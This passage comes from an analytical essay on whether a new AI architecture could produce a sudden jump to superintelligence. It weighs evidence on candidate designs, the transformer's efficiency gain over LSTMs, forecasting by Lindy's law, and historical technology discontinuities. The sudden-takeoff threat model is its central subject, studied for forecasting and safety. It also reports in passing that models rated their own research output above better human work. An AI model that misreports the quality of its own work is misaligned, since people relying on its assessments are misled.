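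*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how newer models did on the test in November. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. None of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. Epoch's first test of whether AI can automate AI research gave a similar result, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from the early evidence that it cannot yet do so.

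These failures look a lot like the missing originality that Benson-Tilsen described, but they might come from how models are trained. Developers can reward a model millions of times for correct proofs because a computer can check them. There is no such check for whether a research plan is interesting, and a model that can't tell good work from bad has no basis for rejecting its first attempt. If that's the problem, better grading would help and no new design is necessary. The 17-point gain between two versions of Fable, released within months of each other, fits this explanation better than the idea that the design lacks something essential, though 11 tasks are too few to settle the matter.

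Demski also argued that LLMs could transform AI research without having every human ability. Critics can always name another weakness, but developers can keep fixing weaknesses one at a time, because a failed experiment does little harm and they can try again. If LLMs get good enough to fix these weaknesses themselves, they might find whatever is still missing.

### What the candidate designs have shown

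Many groups are trying to build the missing parts. Their results so far come from small models or narrow tasks, whereas the leading LLMs probably have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models. These learn to predict how a scene will change and can then plan by comparing the likely results of different actions. V-JEPA 2, which his colleagues at Meta released in 2025, has 1.2 billion weights. It learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting an abstract description of hidden parts of each clip rather than every pixel. After further training on only 62 hours of robot recordings, a version of it could control a robot arm in unfamiliar laboratories to pick up objects and move them. That is impressive data efficiency for a robot, but it is weak evidence about how well the approach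 would work for science or language.

Memory architectures are designed to let a model keep learning during use. In Titans, a design that Google researchers published around the start of 2025, part of the network changes its own weights as it reads, and changes them more when the text is surprising. The largest version had 760 million weights. It did better than transformers of similar size on several language tests and could handle inputs of more than 2 million tokens. Remembering a very long document is still a long way from learning a job over several months.

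Looped transformers pass each token through the same layers several times, so the network can do more computation without storing more weights. Raschka, who writes about LLM architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model with 3 billion weights that runs its 22 layers twice. This takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers but needs only about half as many layer weights. A third pass improved the model slightly, but its developers decided the gain was too small to justify it. In tests of a related design that chooses the number of passes for each token, the ordinary transformer did better at the smallest size, 135 million weights. The looped version often did better at larger sizes, but with the most training compute the results were very close.

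Looping may be the only one of these ideas to have reached a leading model. The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses it, and Latent Space calls the model "lightly looped", but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar puzzles, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Raschka thinks Astra's gains come mainly from better training methods and data, rather than the new architecture. MindStudio, a software company, also notes that the two scores aren't directly comparable, because Astra took the test with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. Even if looping did help, the idea dates from 2018 and took eight years to reach a leading model.

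The startup Pathway combines looping with a memory that changes as the model reads. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are naturally bad at learning from experience and that writing out every step in words is a poor way to reason. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a Pathway model with 150 million weights. With its weights fixed, the model reads a few solved examples of a puzzle, stores what it learns in its memory, and then works on a new one in a series of internal steps without producing any text.

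BDH-CQ solved 29.5% of 400 public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an older and easier test, for $0.0007 each. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 34.2% on its low setting at 57 times the cost, or about 11 times after a price cut. But Pathway trained BDH-CQ only on puzzles of this kind, while Luna can also write code and answer questions about history.

The controlled tests are more informative than the headline score. After seeing examples with two to four coloured bars, the model could sort five bars almost perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 29 out of 36 with six bars, 8 out of 24 with seven, and 1 out of 24 with eight. When the researchers added one example with eight bars, it got 13 out of 24 right. So the model does learn from examples, but a person who understood sorting wouldn't need to see eight bars first. Pathway keeps the exact update rules and the training recipe secret, so outsiders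 can't easily work out which part of the design is responsible for the model's strengths.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model gives another reason for caution. In 2025, this model, with only 27 million weights, did so well on ARC-AGI-1 that some people expected it to lead to a replacement for LLMs. The organisation behind the test then found that the new architecture had contributed very little, since an ordinary transformer of similar size did about as well with the same training procedure.

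Two other well-known efforts had shown even less in public when they attracted attention. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to start Safe Superintelligence in 2024. He said in late 2025 that current models generalize far worse than people, but his company had not released a model by then. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 and founded a startup to work on AI that keeps learning from experience. Their view that something is missing is significant given their standing, but their companies' plans aren't evidence that they have found it.

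None of these designs has matched a leading LLM across a wide range of tasks. That is consistent with Byrnes's view, since he expects the right design to look like a niche curiosity until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. But this also makes his view hard to test, because we would see unimpressive prototypes whether or not one of them was going to work.

### How soon might a new design arrive?

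Scott Alexander's May 2026 estimate in Astral Codex Ten uses only Lindy's law, so it doesn't depend on judging any of the candidates. Under this law, an era of age *t* has a *t*/(*t* + *x*) chance of lasting at least *x* more years. The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the era. If the era will last *T* years in total, the fraction that has passed, *t*/*T*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. At least *x* years remain if that fraction is no more than *t*/(*t* + *x*), and the chance of this is *t*/(*t* + *x*).

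The chance falls to one half when *x* equals *t*, so the median wait for something as important as the transformer is nine more years. The wait varies a lot with the size of the breakthrough. Alexander calculated it for deep learning and the transformer, and the other rows apply the same rule to other advances on his list.

| Last advance of the same size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
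|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chatbots trained on human preferences (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |

The assumption of a random moment ignores everything else we know, including the growth of AI research, but another simple method gives a similar answer for the near future. Deep learning and the transformer are two large advances in 16 years. If such advances arrive at random at that rate, there is a 31% chance of another within three years. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that his new paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050. Alexander's rule gives about a 42% chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer falls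 in that window.

All these figures are for an advance as important as the transformer. The transformer did not produce superintelligence, so a 25% chance of an equally important advance is not a 25% chance of the design that Byrnes fears. The dates also refer to discovery, which people may not recognize straight away, so the transformer's successor could already be described in a paper that hardly anyone has read.

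Alexander doubts that the big companies will look for a far better design while more computing power still produces better LLMs, because a company that gambles on something else risks falling behind. This fits the careers of LeCun, Sutskever and Tworek, who all left large AI companies to pursue their alternatives. But companies do adopt changes that they can add to an existing LLM, as OpenAI did with reasoning models and may have done with looping.

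His argument also applies only to designs that need a big company's resources. Byrnes expects the important experiments to be small, and thinks about ten data-centre chips could train the finished system. A group that can afford those chips doesn't have to persuade anyone to give up on LLMs.

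## How much did past changes of design improve AI?

The transformer is the best test case for claims about architectural breakthroughs, because it displaced nearly every earlier design for language AI and researchers can still train the old designs for comparison. By the usual measure, it equaled roughly two to four years of ordinary progress when it appeared in 2017. Its advantage grew as developers trained larger models.

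### Counting progress in compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new design is the training compute the old design needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the training compute the new one needs to reach the same level. If an old network takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one takes 2 × 10^18, the gain is 3.

Researchers usually measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token before seeing it. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero, but text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get its loss below a certain minimum above zero.

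Above that floor, loss tends to fall as a power of compute. If *C* is training compute and *L* is the part of the loss above the floor, the two designs follow these curves:

old design: *L* = *a* × *C*^(−α)

new design: *L* = *b* × *C*^(−β)

The constants *a* and *b* set the height of each curve, and the exponents α and β set how steeply it falls. Now suppose the old design uses compute *C* and the new one gets the same loss with *C*/*G*, where *G* is the gain. Setting the two losses equal and solving for *G* gives

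*G* = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of *C* is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute, in theory without limit. Such an improvement is scale-dependent, so the same design change can produce a modest gain in a small experiment and an enormous one in a large experiment.

### The transformer against the LSTM

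Before the transformer, the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory). It reads a text one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size, so details from the start of a long passage must share that space with everything that follows. A transformer can access every earlier token directly.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained both designs to find out which ideas had made language models more efficient (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They started from an existing estimate that better algorithms had produced a 22,000-fold efficiency gain by 2023. In their first experiments, they reversed one improvement at a time in a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. These improvements included better ways to mark each token's position, keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range,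 and adjust the weights during training.

Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, including the switch from the LSTM, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. Adding published estimates for things the team hadn't tested, such as better data, still left the total under 100-fold, at least 220 times too small to explain the estimate they started from.

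They found most of the missing gain by training each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM. The exponents were about 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so ten times more compute removed about 14% of the LSTM's remaining loss and 19% of the transformer's. With these exponents, the power of *C* in the formula above is 0.28, so the gain almost doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

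For example, cutting *L* from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 100 times more compute with an LSTM but only 27 times more with a transformer. The gain from switching to a transformer should therefore grow by a factor of about 3.6, and in the experiments it grew from 7.9 to 29. A transformer without its later refinements had almost the same exponent as a modern one, so the steeper curve came from the original transformer design.

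The team revised its figures after the first version of November 2025, and people still quote both sets.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM at the smallest scale | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| The same at a somewhat larger scale | 26 | 29 |
| The same at 2017 compute | 91 | 77 |
| Gain from all improvements at 2023 compute | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Share of that gain due to scale-dependent improvements, counted in doublings | 89% | 88% |

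The "2023 compute" in the table is about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was typical of notable models at the time. GPT-4 used over a thousand times more.

The last three rows are long extrapolations. Anson Ho, who made the original 22,000-fold estimate with colleagues, pointed out in an Epoch AI newsletter that the LSTM runs in the first version stopped below 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extended to 10^23. A trend that is straight for small models might bend somewhere in that range.

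The LSTM may also do better than these experiments suggest, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues switched off dropout, a technique recommended in older training recipes, one LSTM's total loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. More tuning might narrow the gap further, but the gap would have to shrink a lot before the transformer looked like just another small improvement.

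### Why estimates range from 7 to 77

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at only a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, rather than training the old designs themselves, and fitted a formula in which loss falls as models grow, data increases and time passes.

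Their main result, from the time term, was that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. A later update widened the interval to 2 to 21 months, which means that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 1.5 and 64 per year. The 22,000-fold gain comes from compounding the central rate between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain.

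Their formula assumes that the transformer lowers loss by a fixed percentage at every scale, so the estimated gain can hardly grow with compute. It rises only from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25. If the real advantage was growing, the formula would have counted most of that growth as progress over time. The same error could then explain both the low figure for the transformer and the fast rate for everything else.

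Gundlach and colleagues attribute a third figure, 60, to the same paper. It probably comes from earlier work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which Ho and colleagues quote. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 network at translating English into French with 61 times less compute. That comparison covers three years of all kinds of progress, not only the change of architecture. If the compute needed halved every eight months, it would have fallen by a factor of about 23 in three years anyway.

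The estimates contradict each other less than they seem to. The figure of 7 is based on assuming a nearly constant advantage, 61 includes other improvements and applies to translation, and 77 is an extrapolation for predicting text at 2017 compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 at large scale.

All of these estimates count only calculations, which probably understates how much the transformer mattered. An LSTM has to process a passage one token at a time, while a transformer can process all the tokens at once during training, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Ho and colleagues suggest that the transformer may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute. If so, part of the later growth in compute also resulted from the new design.

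### How many years ahead was it?

A *G*-fold gain equals log2(*G*) doublings. At one doubling every eight months, a 7.2-fold gain equals about 1.9 years of progress, a 61-fold gain 4.0 years, and a 77-fold gain 4.2 years. If all of the transformer's gain arrived at once, it was a jump of perhaps two to four years.

Four years of progress in one step would matter a great deal if AI were already close to human level. The transformer also contributed more than all the small improvements of the next six years combined, as one would expect if AI depends on a few key insights. But much of its benefit came later. If we count the Chinchilla correction, which changed how developers used the transformer, its advantage over the LSTM grew from a factor of 77 in 2017 to about 1,300 at 2023 compute. Most of that growth came from spending more on chips, which takes years and is hard to hide.

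The transformer's benefit would have been more sudden if it had been discovered later. If it had been invented in 2023, in a world that had kept scaling up LSTMs, it would have been worth about seven years of progress at once. This is probably the best argument that the transformer's history supports a sudden takeoff, since today's data centres are far larger and could give a new design its full advantage much sooner.

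But the same effect makes a late discovery less likely. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that by 2026 even an awful implementation of the transformer might be 100 times better than an LSTM, when a good one would be 1,000 times better. Somebody would therefore notice the advantage even if they implemented the design badly. A design could stay hidden until it was worth a decade of progress only if it were hard to find for some other reason, such as requiring several new parts that are useless separately.

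A scale-dependent design also gives little warning in small experiments. Anyone who tested the transformer only at the smallest scale would have measured a gain of 6 to 8, and a different design might look worse than its rivals until it is large. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 change that reduces the memory attention needs. It did little for the small models of the time, which had memory to spare, and became important once models grew. (The same dependence on scale affects how far AI could improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, and how well a limit on training compute would work.)

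### Chinchilla and mixture-of-experts

The other big scale-dependent gain in these estimates came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between network size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger network on less text or a smaller network on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured size, under which a developer with ten times more compute would use about 5.4 times more weights and only 1.9 times more text. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each, and demonstrated this with a model named Chinchilla.

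Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching from the old rule to the new one. Their formula gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The larger gain equals about 15 months of progress at the eight-month doubling rate. Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models at the time.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests that the error survived for two years because it made little difference until models were huge, and because finding it required training many expensive models. Researchers corrected it fairly soon after it began to matter. This gain came from a change in how developers used an existing architecture, so developers may find further gains in a new design after adopting it.

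Mixture-of-experts models change the architecture itself. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the small network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore store far more than an ordinary transformer while doing the same number of calculations per token.

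Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts doubles efficiency at every scale. Forethought cites two other studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. If efficiency doubles every eight months, these gains equal roughly two to three years of progress, which is close to some estimates of the gain from the transformer.

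DeepSeek-V3 combined several such changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips, trained it in about 2.8 million chip-hours, an eleventh of the 30.8 million that Meta's Llama 3.1 took on more powerful chips. Josephson credits a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that needs less memory, and arithmetic with fewer digits. The reduction helped DeepSeek catch up with the leading companies but did not put it years ahead of them.

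### Did many small ideas add up?

The eight-month halving suggests a steady stream of inventions. If most of the measured gain came from using the transformer at larger scales, the stream was much thinner. Forethought compares two ways of counting, using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. When compute grows as it did in reality, the gain between 2017 and 2025 is 21,400-fold. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP throughout, it is 155-fold. The time for efficiency to double rises from about 7 months to about 13, and nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the initial switch to the transformer. (The paper's first version gives only 20-fold at 10^18 FLOP in one passage, which is hard to square with its own measurement of 26-fold for the transformer at a smaller scale.)

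Byrnes illustrates the artefact with a thought experiment. Suppose transformers are *N* times more efficient than LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10*N* times more efficient at 2025 scale. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models, the usual method would still show a tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025.

The choice of baseline can determine whether efficiency appears to grow at all. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers with the same design. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the researchers assume that mixture-of-experts transformers are always twice as efficient as ordinary ones. Someone could therefore correctly predict that the 63% trend would continue, even if there were no new inventions.

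Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have added up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He checked this against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 2.5 to running the calculation more efficiently on the chips, and 5 to better learning algorithms. He stresses that he is no expert on training LLMs, and the breakdown is more a plausible story than a measurement.

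Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a very different picture in 2025. He wrote that frontier companies regularly discover improvements, often worth a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10, and guessed that they added up to a combined factor of about 4 per year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. If a company buys more chips, finds that they spend more time idle, and then writes better software to restore utilization, it may record an algorithmic gain that only cancels a loss. But Amodei can see unpublished work that Byrnes can't. Public experiments such as those of Gundlach and colleagues test published ideas, so they would miss a secret improvement.

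Byrnes thinks a scarcity of small improvements supports his prediction of a sudden takeoff. If a design needed thousands of refinements before it worked well, its developers would spend years on them and the rest of the world would have time to react. He thinks the history of LLMs suggests that people fairly quickly get close to the best a design can do with the available data and hardware.

That is a reasonable inference, but it covers only part of his prediction. By 2018, the transformer may have been within a factor of 10 of its best efficiency, but it could still do very little because nobody had trained one with enough compute and data. Byrnes answers that his new design would need little of either. The sudden takeoff he expects depends on that claim, which the transformer's history doesn't support.

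### Has progress become faster?

Some estimates for recent years are far above 3 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels the author trusts most puts the factor at about 60. Taking other evidence into account, the author expects a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

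These lines often rest on only a few models, so chance can have a large effect. Ho gives an extreme example in his newsletter, where GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the improvement would be a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

The "catch-up" in MIRI's title means reaching a level of ability that some model has already reached, which is easier than going beyond it. One method is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but someone has to train the large model first. A sudden breakthrough would have to raise the best level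 anyone has reached, and rapid catch-up is poor evidence for that.

Ho's own best guess is that training becomes about 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, it would have become nearly a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models are fairly similar in design, so Ho doubts that new architectures can explain the gain. He thinks much of it came from better data, including text that other models wrote, and from scale-dependent improvements.

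How large the transformer's gain looks also depends on the normal pace of progress, which is uncertain. The table converts three estimates of that gain into years of progress at three rates.

| Transformer's gain | At 30% a year (Byrnes) | At one halving every 8 months (Ho and colleagues) | At 10 times a year (Ho's later guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 7.5 years | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 61 | 15.7 years | 4.0 years | 1.8 years |
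| 77 | 16.6 years | 4.2 years | 1.9 years |

A discontinuity should be measured against the rate of progress just before it, and nobody knows that rate well. When Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to models other than transformers, they got a doubling time of 8.8 months, but the data were noisy and the result wasn't statistically significant. If progress before 2017 was closer to Byrnes's 30% a year, the transformer brought much more than two to four years of progress at once. So people who argue that small improvements are mostly an artefact should also accept that the big ones stand out more.

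### Reasoning models

The most recent big change of method was the move to reasoning models. It is a useful comparison because developers changed the training but kept much the same architecture. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, at least ten months before the first public release in September 2024.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that early reasoning models improved performance on difficult science and mathematics questions as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. That is about 2.2 years of progress at the eight-month rate. The estimate doesn't cover every kind of task, and reasoning models cost more to run because they produce much more text before answering.

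This method probably depends on scale as well. The training rewards correct answers, so it works only if the model sometimes gets one. A model that solves one problem in a million, rather than one in ten, gives developers almost no successes to reinforce. Forethought notes that the training also stops helping much earlier in small models, although no one has measured its compute-equivalent gain at different scales. Ho thinks the method would have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. So it may have arrived in 2023 because models had only recently become good enough for it, rather than because nobody had thought of it before.

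Reasoning models did speed up progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single scale, and Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The first reasoning model in Epoch's series, o1-mini, scored about 137. The full o1 scored 143 three months later, and o3 reached 147 in April 2025. No single release delivered several years of progress at once, but the faster pace adds up. Two years at 14 points a year puts the best models 16 points higher than two years at 6, and gaining those 16 points at the slower pace would take almost three more years.

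Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-mini. That date is estimated from scattered releases and could easily be off by a few months. AI companies were also putting more effort into reinforcement learning in general, so reasoning models may not account for all of the acceleration.

Progress stayed close to the new line until the middle of 2026. Adding 14 points a year to o1-mini's score gives about 161 for June 2026, and ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 161. The line reaches about 167 in November. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that month that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, up from the previous record of 169 by GPT-6 Astra.

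The new record is about 7 points above the trend line, or half a year ahead of it. The best score rose 13 points in five months, a gain that would normally take about eleven months. Even if a new design, such as GPT-6 Astra's reported looping, caused all of that lead, half a year is much less than the transformer's contribution at the eight-month rate.

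## How often does a technology jump far ahead of its trend?

The transformer put language AI perhaps two to four years ahead of its trend. A design that took AI from modest ability to superintelligence in one step would be a far larger jump, and we can look at other technologies to see how often jumps of that size happen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looks for them in technologies ranging from pyramids to chess programs.

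### Measuring a jump

The researchers pick a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and collect its past values. They decide whether past progress looks more like a straight line or an exponential curve, and compare each new value with what that trend predicted. Suppose a measure was rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and has now reached 800. At the old rate, that rise of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the new value is 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump large if the new value is at least 100 years early, and robust if the old trend was clear enough that the new value plainly breaks it.

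The atomic bomb is the most famous case. An explosive's strength can be measured as the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same work as one kilogram of it. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, that figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first atomic bombs reached about 4,500. At the old rate, the rise from 2 to 4,500 would have taken just over 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress. Fitting a straight line to Grace's round numbers, instead of an exponential, would put it at three million years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, but the jump is large under any sensible choice.

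The price of an explosion shows no such jump.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent (2014 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs in 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs in 1946, with a share of the Manhattan Project | $111,000 |
| US nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

These figures are rough. The $16,800 comes from a bomber pilot's remark that his bomb cost about $25 million, and the prices for conventional explosives leave out the rest of the bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares the cost per death. It finds that atomic bombs cost about the same as firebombing during the war and a tenth as much by 1950.

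AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hardest for improvements there. A new AI design might also start out no cheaper than the people or LLMs it competes with. That would not make it much safer, because the danger depends on what the system can do, and some buyers will pay a great deal for an ability nobody else has.

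### What the survey found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Fifteen of the trends had at least one jump equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate, but the early records were often too patchy to show a clear trend. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
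| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
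| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Some of these jumps happened because a technology had been improving where the chart didn't show it. Planes got faster every year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, so the chart showed all those years of progress at once. Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, calculates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had crossed at its top speed of 30 miles per hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. The missile similarly had to cause a jump, because it coasts for most of its flight and can't cross an ocean unless it is travelling at about 7,000 knots.

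A new AI design could likewise improve quickly on toy problems while being useless for real work, then pass LLMs by a wide margin as soon as it could do real work at all. Byrnes predicts something close to this.

Other jumps came from people who wanted an extreme result more than a useful one. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. The Germans built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians. Still others, such as the atomic bomb and the superconductor, came soon after surprising discoveries in physics.

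Large jumps were most common in features that are only part of what makes a product good. AI Impacts found them in 11 of the 16 trends of this kind, such as ship size, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job. Six trends is a small sample, but the pattern supports the idea that hard work on a goal smooths out progress towards it. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of even ten years. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition, where AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom, won a major contest in 2012. There were only two earlier years to compare AlexNet's result with.

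The survey's ten-year threshold is hard to apply to AI, because AI improves much faster than bridges do. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, ten years of progress is a gain of about 33,000-fold. The transformer's jump of two to four years wouldn't qualify, and neither would the two-year jump to which Greenblatt gave a 10% chance. So jumps that could be dangerous in AI may be much more common than the ones AI Impacts counted.

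### How low is the base rate?

In its separate review of the arguments about AGI, AI Impacts said that none of them justified putting the chance of a large jump in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it called this an open question. At the time, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. The finished survey has 88, of which 20 are robust, so "extremely low" now seems a bit strong.

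The rate also depends on whether one counts by years or by data points. The trends averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years, or a 1% chance per decade. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, so a trend with ten new data points in a decade would have a 13% chance of at least one in that decade. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

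A reader of the 2021 exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky had tried to avoid this bias by going through the histories of 50 technologies, and judged that 12 (24%) plausibly had a big jump. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, found this reasonable but pointed out that a jump anywhere in a technology's history is much more likely than one at a particular moment. If AI has a 24% chance of one big jump in a century, and every year is equally likely, the chance of a jump in the five years around when AI reaches human level is only 1.2%.

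AI Impacts considered about a dozen reasons why AI might be an exception. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, which somebody could find in one step. The group replied that people have invented many simple things and that large jumps are still rare. Another is that software is easy to copy, so there could be millions of copies of the first AGI within days. But all software is easy to copy, and a new audio player doesn't transform the world, because everyone already has a slightly worse one.

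A third argument is that a small improvement can have a huge effect if it crosses a threshold, as when a boat becomes just good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts replied with the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such guns would be very expensive and value for money would improve only slightly. A related argument is that overtaking humans is itself a threshold, since humans do nearly all the thinking in the economy. AI Impacts doubted this because people differ widely in skill, and machines overtake them at different times in different tasks.

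The reply about copying works only if a slightly worse AI is already in use, which people who expect a sudden breakthrough deny. The reply about the gun depends on manufacturers knowing where the threshold is. A few years before the atomic bomb, even physicists generally didn't think such a weapon was possible, so nobody could have spent money on it in advance. Katja Grace was not very confident in her side of the argument. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), she noted that many people who had thought about the subject gave a sudden, local takeoff a substantial probability, and concluded that she was "probably missing things".

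### Could a rich industry miss a small idea?

In 2021, Christiano argued that a large, well-funded industry is unlikely to overlook a small idea with a huge payoff. Valuable things usually need many pieces, so a first version with only the key idea tends to be crude. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but planes had to improve a lot before they mattered to most travellers. A bigger payoff also attracts more people, who find the easy improvements early. Christiano therefore expected big jumps mainly in areas where few people work, and thought few people work there because the rewards are small. He expected AI to develop like computers, cars or solar panels. He saw nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what was plausible, and even those took years and tens of billions of dollars.

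Yudkowsky answered that the measure people have plotted may not capture what matters. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in a 1988 book that a humanlike machine would need 10 trillion operations per second, and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010. Yudkowsky thought Moravec was right about the computers but wrong about AI, because AI also needed better algorithms and Moravec had not plotted their progress. Christiano replied that the book also predicted human-level machines in about 40 years, or around 2030, and that this still looked like one of the better forecasts of its time.

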